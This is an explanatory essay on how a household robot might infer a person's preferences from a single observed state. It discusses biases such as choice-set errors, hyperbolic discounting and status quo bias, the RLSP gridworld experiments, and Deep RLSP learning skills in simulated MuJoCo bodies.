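If Alice leaves the wall alone nine times as often as she works on it, leaving it alone is worth about 2.2 points more to her. This may be because a shelf would be of little use to her, because she cares mainly about today, or because she believes the shelf would fall down. Further assumptions can distinguish between these reasons. For example, if the analyst already knows the reward, as with a server who simply wants to win the game, the analyst can infer the person's beliefs from the same choices.

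*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds the possibility that people barely consider their options. Its model of a choice between two options, with rewards $v_1$ and $v_2$, can be written as

$$\text{log odds of choosing option 1}=a\,(v_1-v_2)+d$$

Here *a* is how closely the person attends to the difference, and *d* is a default, a pull towards one option regardless of its merits. Let option 1 be the bare wall, with log odds of 2.2 as before. Alice may give the matter her full attention (*a* = 1), have no default, and value the bare wall 2.2 points more than a shelf. Or she may value a shelf two points more than the bare wall, but hardly think about walls (*a* = 0.1) and have a default of 2.4 towards leaving it bare. The paper proves that some set of defaults will make any rewards consistent with any choices, so collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help. If the robot could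 rule out defaults, it could learn from the choices which option Alice preferred, though not by how much, but leaving things alone is the most likely default.

Changing a person's circumstances can provide evidence that observation alone can't. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) starts from the finding that a biased person in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased person in another with differently scaled rewards. It proposes telling them apart by intervening in the environment, using adapted versions of techniques that attackers use to corrupt a learning system's rewards. A household robot could intervene much more mildly, such as by leaving a drill and brackets on the table. Alice might then put up a shelf if she had only lacked the tools, but she would not if she were indifferent to having one.

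*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how people weigh one type of mistake against another when they make separate yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. It proves that their preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the people don't decide optimally. Almost everyone makes the same choice when a decision is easy, so an observer learns little from it about what anyone values. But the method needs a record of decisions, and Alice's wall may be bare because she never made a decision about it.

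### Options that were never there

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies a different mistake, in which the robot misjudges what the person could have done. In its example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts, and the shopper buys the one in flashy packaging without noticing the other, which is cheaper and holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

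The options that a person actually had, or believed they had, are their *choice set*. Freedman and colleagues treat the observed state as a choice too, made from all the states that the person could have reached in the *T* steps before the robot arrived. If Alice is noisily rational, the probability that she chooses option *c* from choice set *C* is

$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{r_\theta(c')}}$$

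where $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward of *c* under weights *θ*. Suppose the robot begins with a belief of 0.3 that a shelf is worth two points to Alice, 0.5 that it is worth nothing and 0.2 that it is worth minus two. If it assumes that she could have had either a shelf or a bare wall, then seeing the bare wall changes these beliefs to 0.08, 0.54 and 0.38. If a shelf was never possible, the bare wall was her only option and the beliefs should not change at all. The wrong choice set has nearly doubled the robot's belief that she dislikes shelves.

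Freedman and colleagues measured the damage by simulating a person who demonstrates a route to a goal across a grid of 400 squares, some covered in lava. The person always picks the best route in their choice set, and a robot infers from that route how bad lava and delay are. In 24 tests for each kind of error, the researchers measured how much reward a robot with the wrong choice set lost compared with one that knew the right one. The median loss was zero for every kind, which means many errors made no difference.

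Some errors caused large losses, though. When the robot knew about all of the person's real options but wrongly counted the best route as one of them, the average loss was 0.23. When the robot was also unaware of some real options, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. To see why, suppose Alice can keep her books only on the floor or in a damp cellar, and she chooses the floor. The robot doesn't know about the cellar, and it thinks she could have used a shelf or a bookcase. The floor looks like the worst of the three options on the robot's list, so the robot concludes that she must want her books there.

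In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot's choice set contained one more route, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected this route, so it learned a badly wrong reward function, with a loss of 0.67. A change that never occurred to Alice can mislead a robot in the same way.

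Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set when in doubt, since a set that includes all of the person's real options avoids the worst errors. But this advice can mislead the robot about unmade changes. Adding the cellar to the robot's list would correct its conclusion about the books, but adding more furniture that Alice could never have had would make it more confident that she likes the floor. The experiments used randomly chosen sets of routes and tested learning from demonstrations rather than from observed states, so we can infer little about real homes from the size of the losses.

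### False beliefs and temptation

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to model particular human errors and let the robot infer which ones apply. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to the present. In its model, a reward *d* days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where a larger *k* means a stronger tendency. With *k* at 1, a person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and then switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

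The same formula can explain why a wall stays bare for years. Suppose putting up a shelf takes Alice six points of effort on the day, and the shelf is worth ten points to her from the next day. Doing it today is worth −6 + 10/2, or −1, so she leaves it. Doing it tomorrow is worth −6/2 + 10/3, or about 0.33, so she plans to do it tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same and she puts it off again, so she may never put up the shelf, even though she wants it and it would be worth the effort.

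A noisily rational model handles systematic mistakes badly because it treats each error as a separate accident, like a coin landing on tails. Shah pointed out on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that such a model can explain a systematic mistake only as a coin that lands on tails every time. That is so unlikely that, under the model, the person more likely wanted the result.

Evans and colleagues tested their alternative with a simulated person walking to lunch. A *naive* person sets off towards a vegetarian café without foreseeing the temptation of a doughnut shop on the way, and goes into the shop. A *sophisticated* person foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The model infers the person's preferences, beliefs and type together from such routes. In one test, the person went to the doughnut shop on two of three days and took the longer route to the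 café on the other. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The new model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 people who saw the same routes also thought so.

In one scenario, a noodle shop on the longer route was closed. Perhaps the person wanted noodles, falsely believed the shop was open, and settled for the café after finding it shut. Many people who wrote their own explanations suggested this, and the model also rated it as likely.

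These results show that a robot can consider such explanations, but not that it finds the right one. With a margin of error of seven points, the 54 per cent could be an even split. The researchers also judged the model by how well it matched other people's guesses, since a simulated walker has no preferences beyond those its programmers gave it. More importantly for Alice's robot, the evidence of temptation came from the person's route, and a robot that saw only where the person ended up each day would have had much less reason to suspect it. If Alice keeps putting off a shelf, her robot has no route to observe, unless she has taken some step towards it, such as buying the brackets.

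A more ambitious idea is to learn the errors from data instead of listing them in advance. Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), with a neural network as the planner. Shah told AXRP that when they trained it only to match simulated behaviour, the reward function they got was about as useful as a random one, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. To get around this, they either gave the method the true rewards for half of the tasks, so that it could learn the biases there and apply them to the rest, or started the planner as perfectly rational and let it change only as much as the behaviour required. In his earlier interview with the Future of Life Institute, Shah said that this could sometimes do better than assuming perfect rationality in simplified settings, but he leaned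 towards seeing the results as negative.

### When people keep what they have

People also tend to keep an arrangement because it is the one they have. In a series of experiments, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, found that people keep their present option disproportionately often. They found the same tendency in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) describes one of the experiments, in which people imagined investing an inheritance in one of four ways. They were more likely to choose an investment if the money was already in it.

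A common explanation is *loss aversion*, which means that giving something up feels worse than gaining the same thing feels good. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* gives the example of an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and could now sell it for $200 a bottle. He will neither sell a bottle nor buy another at that price. A robot that found him with a bottle would infer that he prefers it to $200, and a robot that found him with $200 and no wine would infer the opposite. Both would be right about which trade he would refuse, but they wouldn't have learned which outcome is better for him, and it isn't clear that his choices could show this.

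The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a *reversal test* for status quo bias in 2006. The test is to ask someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present amount is close to the best possible, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect the bias.

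A robot can infer that a quantity is at a good value only if something pushed it towards one. Suppose Alice's living room is at 19 degrees, and the robot infers that warmer and cooler would both be worse. That inference is reasonable if she adjusts the thermostat every few days, but not if the previous tenant set it and she has never found the controls. The robot can also infer that the oxygen level in the air is good, even though nobody chose it, because bodies that evolved in this air would do badly with much more or much less. It can't infer that a sofa is in a good position if the movers just happened to drop it there.

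Failing the test doesn't mean that the sofa should move. Bostrom and Ord accept that the drawbacks of a change can outweigh its benefits, and Alice may have grown fond of the sofa where it is. An accident can give better evidence of her preference. Suppose a leak forces her to push the sofa to the window for a month. If she leaves it there after the leak is fixed, she probably never had much of a preference for the old place, but dragging it back that evening would show that she did. A robot that arrives later and sees only its final position can't tell whether the sofa ever moved.

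### Whether a robot can do better than the person

Shah has argued that a system can't exceed human performance unless it has a good model of human mistakes. If a robot assumes that Alice behaves optimally, it will infer a reward function for which her behaviour is the best possible, so when it optimises that function it will find nothing better than what she already does. Shah's example for the Future of Life Institute was a graduate student who procrastinates and misses a deadline. A robot that assumes the student planned well might infer that graduate students like to miss deadlines, and help them miss the next one.

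Even a crude model of human mistakes lets a robot choose slightly better than the person it learns from. A noisily rational Alice picks the better of two actions one point apart about 73 per cent of the time, so a robot that has correctly inferred her preference and always picks the better action will gain, on average, about a quarter of a point per choice over her. This corrects her occasional slips but not a mistake she makes consistently, because the robot will take that for a preference.

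The argument also assumes that the robot has the same options as Alice and that they take the same effort. If a shelf is worth ten points to her but would take twelve points of effort, she is right not to put one up. A robot that can do the job with one point of effort would leave her nine points better off without correcting any mistake. Similarly, a robot that infers from a basket of apples that she wants apples picked can pick from branches she can't reach. So a system can exceed human performance without modeling human mistakes if it has learned what the person wants and has abilities the person lacks.

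The robot must consider Alice's abilities when it infers what she wants, and its own when it decides what to do. Shah made a related point about evolution to the Future of Life Institute. If evolution could have created any organism from nothing, the millions of years it took to produce humans would suggest that it was not aiming at reproductive success. If the robot likewise assumes that Alice can drill as easily as it can, it will take her bare wall as a sign that she isn't interested. The reward function of Shah and colleagues makes this error easy because it scores only states of the room and has no term for effort.

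Even with costs in the model, the bare wall gives limited guidance. Suppose the robot initially thinks that a shelf could be worth anything from −10 to 20 points to Alice, with every value equally likely, and that she makes no mistakes. The wall then shows only that a shelf is worth less to her than it would cost her:

| What a shelf would cost Alice | What the bare wall shows about its value to her | Average value | Robot's expected gain if its own cost is 1 |
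|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Below 2 | −4 | −5 |
| 12 points | Below 12 | 1 | 0 |
| She can't put one up | Nothing | 5 | 4 |

The harder a change was for Alice, the less her inaction suggests that she doesn't want it, and the stronger the case for a capable robot to make it. But the gain of four points in the last row comes entirely from what the robot believed before it looked at the wall. The same robot should leave the wall alone if it starts with a more pessimistic belief. Shah concluded that, in practice, a robot should mostly leave things as they are. This is still good advice for changes that Alice has never begun, even when she has made no mistakes, because the robot can't learn from its extra abilities which of those changes she would like.

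## Gridworld experiments with one observed state

The purple door, the vase and the basket of apples come from simulations that Shah and colleagues built to test RLSP, their algorithm for inferring a reward function from one observed state. Each simulation is a *gridworld*, a floor of squares on which Alice or the robot moves one square at a time. A gridworld has so few states and actions that a computer can work out the consequences of every move. Because the researchers choose what Alice wants, which they could not do with a real person, they can also check whether the robot infers it correctly.

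### How RLSP works

In principle, the robot could try every reward function Alice might have, simulate what she would do over *T* steps under each one, and check whether the room could end up as it is now. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe this procedure to explain why the approach should work. The robot couldn't do this in practice, because the weights in a reward function can take any value, so there are infinitely many functions to try. RLSP instead starts from one guess at the weights and keeps improving it.

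To judge a guess, the robot works out how Alice would behave if those were her weights. Let the robot arrive at step 0, so that Alice began at step −*T*. Two formulas give the value of everything she could do. The robot applies them to the last step first and then works back to the beginning:

$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot f(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta\cdot f(s)$ is the reward for being in state *s*, which is the sum of the state's features, each multiplied by its weight. The dynamics give $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*. $Q_t(s,a)$ is the reward of the state Alice is in, plus the average value of the states her action could lead to. $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in state *s* before she chooses an action. If one action is far better than the rest, *V* is almost the same as that action's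 *Q*. If several are equally good, *V* is somewhat higher than their *Q*.

Alice is noisily rational, so she chooses action *a* with probability

$$\pi_t(a\mid s,\theta)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}$$

Subtracting *V* makes the probabilities of her actions add up to one.

A *trajectory*, *τ*, is one complete history: the state in which Alice began, followed by each of her actions and the state it led to. Its probability is

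$$p(\tau\mid\theta)=p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability that the room began in that state. Each step then contributes two more factors, the probability that Alice chose her action and the probability that this action led to the next state. The weights *θ* affect only Alice's choices, so the robot can learn about them only by inferring what she chose.

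The robot saw none of these choices, so it adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that end in the observed state $s_0$. It wants the weights that make this sum, $p(s_0\mid\theta)$, as large as possible. RLSP looks for them by *gradient ascent*, which means changing the weights slightly in the direction that increases the sum fastest, and repeating this until no small change helps. In a world where every action has one fixed outcome, the direction is

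$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid s_0,\theta)\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}f(s_t)-F(s_{-T})\right]$$

The square brackets compare two totals. The sum of $f(s_t)$ is how much of each feature one possible history contains, such as the number of steps with a broken vase in the room. $F(s_{-T})$ is the amount the robot would expect from the same starting state if its current guess were right. If the history contains fewer broken vases than expected, the weight on broken vases goes down. The factor in front of the brackets is the probability of that history given the observed state and the current guess, so more likely histories have more influence. Lindner and colleagues describe each update to the guess as a move towards what the person must have done and away from what the person would do under the guessed reward.

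When actions can have several outcomes, RLSP adds a correction so that lucky outcomes don't count as intended. If Alice carried a ladder past the vase and happened not to hit it, she didn't know beforehand that the vase would survive. The correction therefore gives weight to the other outcomes her action could have had.

Here is the whole calculation in a world small enough to work out by hand. Alice crosses a hall twice, and each time she can walk round a vase or through it. A broken vase stays broken. The only feature is the number of broken vases, with weight *θ*, and the robot finds the vase whole. Only one history fits, in which she walked round it both times, and the formulas above give it a probability of

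$$p(\text{whole}\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}+2e^{2\theta}}$$

| Guess at the weight on a broken vase | Probability that the vase is whole | Steps with a broken vase that the guess predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.74 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| −2 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Starting with a weight of 0, the robot expects 1.25 steps with a broken vase, but the only possible history has none. The difference is −1.25, so the weight falls. It would keep falling indefinitely, because a more negative weight always makes an intact vase more probable. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a *Gaussian prior*, a bell-shaped curve that makes weights less plausible the further they are from zero. With a standard deviation of 1, the weight settles at about −0.73, where the prior's pull towards zero balances the remaining difference.

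In larger worlds, many histories end in the same state. If Alice chooses among five actions at each of ten steps, she can act in nearly ten million ways. RLSP avoids listing them all by using *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. For each state at each step, it stores the probability of being there and a running total for the gradient, then uses them to compute the same values for the next step. A world with forty states then needs about 2,000 updates instead of a list of nearly ten million histories. The robot must still be able to list every possible state, and Lindner and colleagues noted two years later that nobody had yet done this outside gridworlds.

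### Five worlds and four robots

For each gridworld, Shah and colleagues defined Alice's true reward, a specified reward, her starting state and the state the robot observes. In all but one case, the specified reward leaves out part of what Alice wants. The robot adds its inferred reward to the specified reward, using a multiplier *λ* to set the balance between them, and then plans its actions. It needs the specified reward because the inferred reward's bias towards the status quo would often keep it standing still. The researchers scored the robot by the true reward it could expect to earn, as a share of the maximum possible. In the main tests, the robot also knew Alice's starting state.

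They compared RLSP with three robots that infer nothing about Alice. One follows the specified reward alone. Another also pays a penalty for departing from the observed state, so that it maximizes

$$\theta_{\text{spec}}\cdot f(s)-\lambda\,\lVert f(s)-f(s_0)\rVert$$

where the last term measures how far the present features are from the observed ones. The remaining robot uses relative reachability, which penalizes it for losing access to states that it could have reached if it had done nothing. The researchers tuned *λ* for every method, so a badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

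In the room with the vase, the features are the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, and whether they are at each door. Alice had crossed the room without stepping on the vase. RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and its robot walked around the vase to the purple door. It also inferred a small positive weight on carpets, because Alice's likely routes happened to cross them. The robots using either penalty also left the vase intact, but the robot with only the specified reward broke it.

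The toy train environment tests whether a robot can tell its own effects from things that happen anyway. A train runs round a fixed track in the same room and breaks if anyone steps on it. The environment adds features for a broken train and for each position on the track. RLSP gave broken trains a negative weight and gave the positions no weight, because the train moves by itself. Relative reachability also led its robot past the train without breaking it. The robot penalized for every departure from the observed features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

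The orchard has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice began and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot must infer any task from the scene. The features count apples in the basket and on the trees, and record the robot's location and whether it is carrying an apple. RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples on the trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. Shah and colleagues call the last two weights spurious because Alice cares only about apples in the basket. But every apple in the basket was picked from a tree and carried there, so the robot can't tell from the scene which of these Alice values. The robot still picked apples with the inferred weights, whereas it picked none under either penalty.

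In the battery world, the train can no longer break, but it stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries, and the robot finds one left and the train still running. Nobody will replace the batteries. Alice wants the train to run and the robot to be at the purple door. She asks for both in the easy version, but in the hard version she asks only for the robot to be at the door, so a robot that only follows her instruction lets the train stop. RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train running and also that she doesn't want batteries around, because using up a battery fits both explanations almost equally well. Its robot succeeded in both versions, leaving the purple door only to deliver the last battery. The penalties count using that battery as a side effect, so robots with a penalty succeeded in the easy version only when the penalty was small, and failed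 in the hard version.

In the last world, Alice began in the bottom left corner, and no sensible path to her destination went near the vase, but the robot's shortest path went over it. RLSP inferred a weight close to zero on broken vases, and its robot broke the vase. The robot expects Alice to break almost no vases on her way, whether or not she cares about them, and she broke none, so the gradient gives RLSP almost nothing to learn from. Both penalties protected the vase, because they don't depend on where Alice has been.

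| World | Specified reward alone | Penalty for departing from observed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
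| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

RLSP succeeds most often, but some failures are worse for Alice than others. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to judging an AI system only against the best possible performance, since a system can fall short of that and still do good. They propose asking first whether it does worse than if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, a robot that leaves the apples on the trees does Alice no harm, while one that breaks the far-away vase leaves her worse off, though not catastrophically. In these worlds, relative reachability never leaves her worse off than having no robot, and RLSP does so once. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid damage could reasonably choose the relative reachability penalty.

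The penalties also could not have succeeded in the orchard, because a robot whose only reward is a penalty can never score above zero, and it scores zero by standing still. RLSP's success there shows an ability that penalties lack by design, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well RLSP picks the right task from several.

### Goals Alice had already begun

Of these experiments, only the ones with apples and batteries give evidence that a robot can learn from one observed state a positive goal, which requires it to change something. Learning only what to leave alone would not be enough for either task. In the orchard, the robot must pick apples that would otherwise stay on the trees, and in the hard battery world, it must use a battery that its instruction doesn't mention.

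In both worlds, however, Alice had already made the same kind of change. She had put two apples in the empty basket and used one of her two batteries to run the train. The robot continues her work rather than finding an improvement she hadn't made.

Even so, continuing someone's work can be useful. In the battery world, the robot does something Alice wants but forgot to ask for, which both penalties discourage. But its inference about batteries is right partly because the gridworld offers so few options. Alice may want the train to run or may want to get rid of batteries, and the robot acts on a mixture of the two. If the room had a bin, a robot that had learned mostly the second wish might throw the last battery away.

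Shah and colleagues doubt whether a robot should always take up the tasks it infers. If Alice asks it to water the trees, it may finish the harvest instead, which she may not want. They suggest separating the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing and the conditions she wanted to preserve while doing it, so that the robot could keep the conditions and drop the task. For example, walking to another door would be a task, and keeping the vase intact would be a condition. They didn't test this. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that watching many people might make the separation possible, since their tasks would vary while most of their conditions would be the same. With one person and one state, the robot has little evidence for telling tasks from conditions. Dropping everything that looks like a task would also mean giving up the apple harvest, which is the method's best result.

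### If the robot doesn't know how the room began

In most homes, nobody can tell the robot what the home looked like earlier, so Shah and colleagues ran the tests again with a uniform prior, which treats every possible starting state as equally likely. The robot then has to consider many more histories, including some in which Alice had to do very little.

This weakened most of the inferences. In the room with the vase, the negative weight on broken vases became smaller, because Alice could have started in places where she had no chance to break anything. In the orchard, the basket might already have held one or two apples when she began. In that case she picked fewer and probably cared less about them, so the weight on apples in the basket also became smaller. The robot still went round the vase and harvested the apples.

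Some inferences improved. The weight on carpets fell from slightly positive to almost zero, which is correct. When the robot knew where Alice had started, it had only a few histories to consider, and most crossed a carpet. With more possible starting points, many of her routes missed the carpets, so the robot no longer inferred that she wanted to be on one. The weight on broken trains became slightly more negative. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because Alice had more chances to break the train in histories where she started near it.

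The clearest improvement was in the room with the far-away vase, where the robot now succeeded. The robot considered that Alice might have started at the purple door, in which case her shortest route would have gone over the vase. Because the vase was intact, the robot inferred that she may have avoided it, and did the same. Alice hadn't been anywhere near the vase, so the robot acted correctly on the basis of events that hadn't happened. It would also have protected a worthless object in the same spot.

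In the battery world, RLSP also inferred, oddly, a very small positive weight on the train losing charge. This came from some of the histories that could have led to the state the robot finds. The train must have received its battery exactly two steps before that state, so if it had begun with very little charge, Alice must have let it stop even though she had a battery available. The weight had no effect on what the robot did.

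Shah and colleagues concluded that RLSP is quite robust to a uniform prior, and that designers may not need to choose the prior with much care. This is plausible for a world where only some apples can be moved. In a real flat, a uniform prior would make the furniture as likely to have started in a heap by the door as in any other arrangement. A robot that used this prior and assumed a long enough past might infer that Alice chose the place of every chair, even if a landlord had put most of them there.

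### If the robot misjudges how long Alice has been there

The robot must also assume a value for the planning horizon, *T*. Shah and colleagues varied this assumption while keeping the robot's own time to act fixed. They used the uniform prior because a robot that knows the starting state will often detect that the observed state could not have been reached from it in the assumed number of steps.

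The robot did worse when the assumed past was too short. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served many purposes, so the robot remains uncertain about her wishes even if it knows exactly what the actions were.

When the robot assumed a past that was too long, it still correctly inferred what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is better evidence of care. But it became worse at inferring that Alice wants apples picked. Suppose a trip to a tree and back takes five steps. In ten steps, Alice had time for two trips and made both. If the robot assumes that she had 100 steps, she would have had time for twenty, so two apples suggest that she wasn't very interested.

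The batteries also became harder to explain. If Alice had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in, and the train must have stood still for most of that time. She would have acted much sooner if she wanted the train to run, and would have had no reason to act if she didn't. No reward function fits this history well, and the robot did worse.

A robot that overestimates how long Alice has been in the room will tend to be too passive. It will preserve what she has left intact but not continue the work she has begun. This may be the safer error for a household robot, but the longer the robot assumes people have been acting, the more work it must see before it will continue any of it. This is a problem for seasonal work such as apple picking, which a person might do for only one week a year.

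Shah and colleagues found that with a wrong *T* the robot's performance fell gradually towards what the specified reward alone would have achieved, so using RLSP did no harm. They warned that this might hold only in their gridworlds. People make long plans with many stages, and a robot that assumes too short a past may see only one stage and mistake it for the purpose of the whole plan. Lindner and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later said that a wrong *T* could cause bad results. The two statements are compatible because the gridworlds contain no long plans.

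### What the gridworlds assume

Shah and colleagues call their environments proofs of concept and acknowledge that some of the assumptions are unrealistic. The robot knows the dynamics completely. RLSP depends on this knowledge, and the robot can't learn the dynamics from the observed state, since one state contains no examples of change. A robot without this knowledge would have to learn the dynamics while acting, and revise what it had inferred about Alice as its model improved.

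The researchers also chose the features by hand, which helps the robot a good deal. Their list for the first room contains the number of broken vases, the carpets and the doors. A robot in a real room would have to consider thousands of other things that Alice might have cared about, and many of them would fit the scene equally well. Even with this short list, the robot gave carpets a small accidental weight. It did no harm, but many such weights might lead the robot to avoid or seek out things for no reason.

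Each world also contains one person, who acts only before the robot arrives. Marklund and colleagues note that what people do afterwards is also evidence of their preferences, because it tends to move the world towards states they prefer. Alice might return to the orchard the next morning with a larger basket, or carry the two apples indoors and bake. Either action would reveal more about her wishes than another calculation from the same scene, but RLSP has no way to use it.

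None of the evidence came from real human behavior. The researchers wrote both the wishes and the scene meant to reveal them, so the tests check whether RLSP draws the intended conclusion from clues arranged for it. They don't measure how often real rooms contain clues this good. Each kind of problem also has only one layout, so the table of successes and failures is a list of demonstrations, and its five successes out of six can't be read as a success rate.

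RLSP's weights also don't distinguish a feature about which the scene contains no evidence from one to which Alice is known to be indifferent. The prior is centred on zero, so both features get a weight near zero. The robot broke the far-away vase because it treated a lack of evidence about the vase as if Alice didn't mind it being broken. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that draws many samples from the whole range of plausible weights. These samples could have shown that the weight on the vase was very uncertain, and a cautious robot could then have walked round it. But in the first trials the samples were noisy and slow to compute, and Shah and colleagues averaged them into a single estimate, which discards the uncertainty. They didn't test that version further.

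None of the environments contains a change that Alice would welcome but has never begun. It would be easy to build one that does by modifying the orchard environment so that Alice spends all her time on an errand elsewhere. The basket would then be empty both when she begins and when the robot arrives, but her true reward would still favour apples in the basket.

The gradient formula is enough to predict the result, at least if nothing in the orchard happens by chance and nobody takes apples out of the basket. Every possible history then contains zero apples in the basket at every step. The robot can't expect fewer than zero apples, whatever weights it guesses. The difference between the history and the guess is therefore zero or negative, so it can't raise the weight on apples in the basket above zero. The prior only pulls the weight back towards zero. The robot will end up either indifferent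 to harvesting or slightly opposed to it, and with no other reward it will leave the apples where they are.

Broken vases have been absent throughout Alice's past, so RLSP can't give them a positive weight, which is correct because she doesn't want any. Apples in the basket have also been absent, so the same calculation can't give them a positive weight either, whatever the choice of *T* or the computing time, even though she would like some. The weight against apples should be much smaller, though, because nobody fills a basket by accident.

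## Simulated robots that learn a skill from a single state

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* presents the main successor to RLSP, called *Deep RLSP* because it adds the neural networks of deep learning. Lindner and colleagues gave the algorithm a single state of a simulated animal balancing on its front leg, and it learned a rough version of the same trick. It had no reward function or instructions, and nobody rated its attempts. It learned this even though the orchard calculation suggests that an algorithm can learn little about new goals from one observed state.

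The Cheetah is one of several jointed bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning. Its state is a list of joint positions and speeds, each of which can take any value within a range. The Cheetah therefore has infinitely many possible states, too many for RLSP, which has to store a probability for each one.

### Working backwards from one state

Deep RLSP samples some likely histories instead of adding up all of them. Starting from the observed state, it estimates which action the animal took last, then which state the animal was in when it took that action, and repeats these two steps as far back as needed. One network, the *inverse policy*, estimates the actions, and another, the *inverse dynamics model*, estimates the earlier states. Every history built this way ends in the observed state, so the algorithm spends no computation on the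 far larger number that end elsewhere.

The algorithm also needs features, and it is hard to say in advance which measurements of a body capture balancing on one leg. Hand-written features worked in the gridworlds, but here the researchers used a *variational autoencoder*, a network trained to compress each state into a short list of numbers and rebuild the state from that list. These numbers are the features, $\phi(s)$, and the reward is still a weighted sum of them, $\theta\cdot\phi(s)$.

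The weights change in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

where 𝔼 is an average over simulated histories. The backward histories lead to the observed state, and the forward ones come from a robot trained on the current guess at the reward. This is the same comparison as in the gridworlds, with samples in place of a complete sum.

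Suppose one feature measures forward speed, and a backward history of three steps has speeds of 4, 5 and 5, for a total of 14. Under the first guess at the reward, the robot only twitches on the spot, and its total is 1. The difference is 13, so the weight on speed goes up. After more training the robot runs, its total reaches 12, and the next increase is much smaller. When the two totals match, the weight stops changing.

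The parts learn in different ways:

| Part | What it does | How it learns | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature encoder | Turns a state into a short list of features | By compressing states and rebuilding them | Random movements |
| Inverse dynamics model | Estimates the previous state from the present state and the last action | By predicting recorded steps | Random movements |
| Policy | Chooses actions under the current guess at the reward | By reinforcement learning | Its own trial and error |
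| Inverse policy | Estimates the last action from the present state | By predicting recorded steps | Recordings of the policy in use |
| Forward dynamics | Gives the next state | No learning, because the simulator supplies it | None |

None of this data comes from people, so it is easy to collect, but random movements are a poor record of skilled ones. Several earlier states can often lead to the same present state, and a model trained on recordings will tend to predict the earlier states that were common in them. A body that moves at random seldom balances on its front leg, so the inverse dynamics model has few examples of how a Cheetah gets into that position. A robot that collected its data by moving at random in Alice's room would also break many vases. Lindner and colleagues say the method mainly needs good inverse models and good features, and they doubt that their simple ways of training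 them would work in much bigger environments or on real robots.

### Running, hopping and balancing

In the first tests, the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning, with a known reward, to train simulated bodies to walk, run or hop forward. They then gave Deep RLSP a single state from one of these trained bodies, from which it had to infer that the body should move forward. They focused on the Cheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Both learned to move forward, though not as well as bodies trained directly on the true reward.

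Lindner and colleagues point out that learning a skill from a single state is a little easier than it sounds, because a MuJoCo state includes velocities as well as positions. A state taken while the Cheetah is running therefore shows that it is moving and in which direction, which would be harder to work out from a photograph.

Balancing was a more interesting test because it is hard to describe in a reward function. The researchers produced the skill with DADS, an algorithm that discovers distinct ways of moving without a reward. From a single balancing state, Deep RLSP learned the general form of the skill, although the Cheetah did not balance especially well and its head sometimes touched the ground. The researchers had no true reward to score it by, so they compared videos. Videos are enough to tell balancing from running or lying down, but they give only a rough idea of how well the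 Cheetah balanced, and the people judging them knew which skill to look for.

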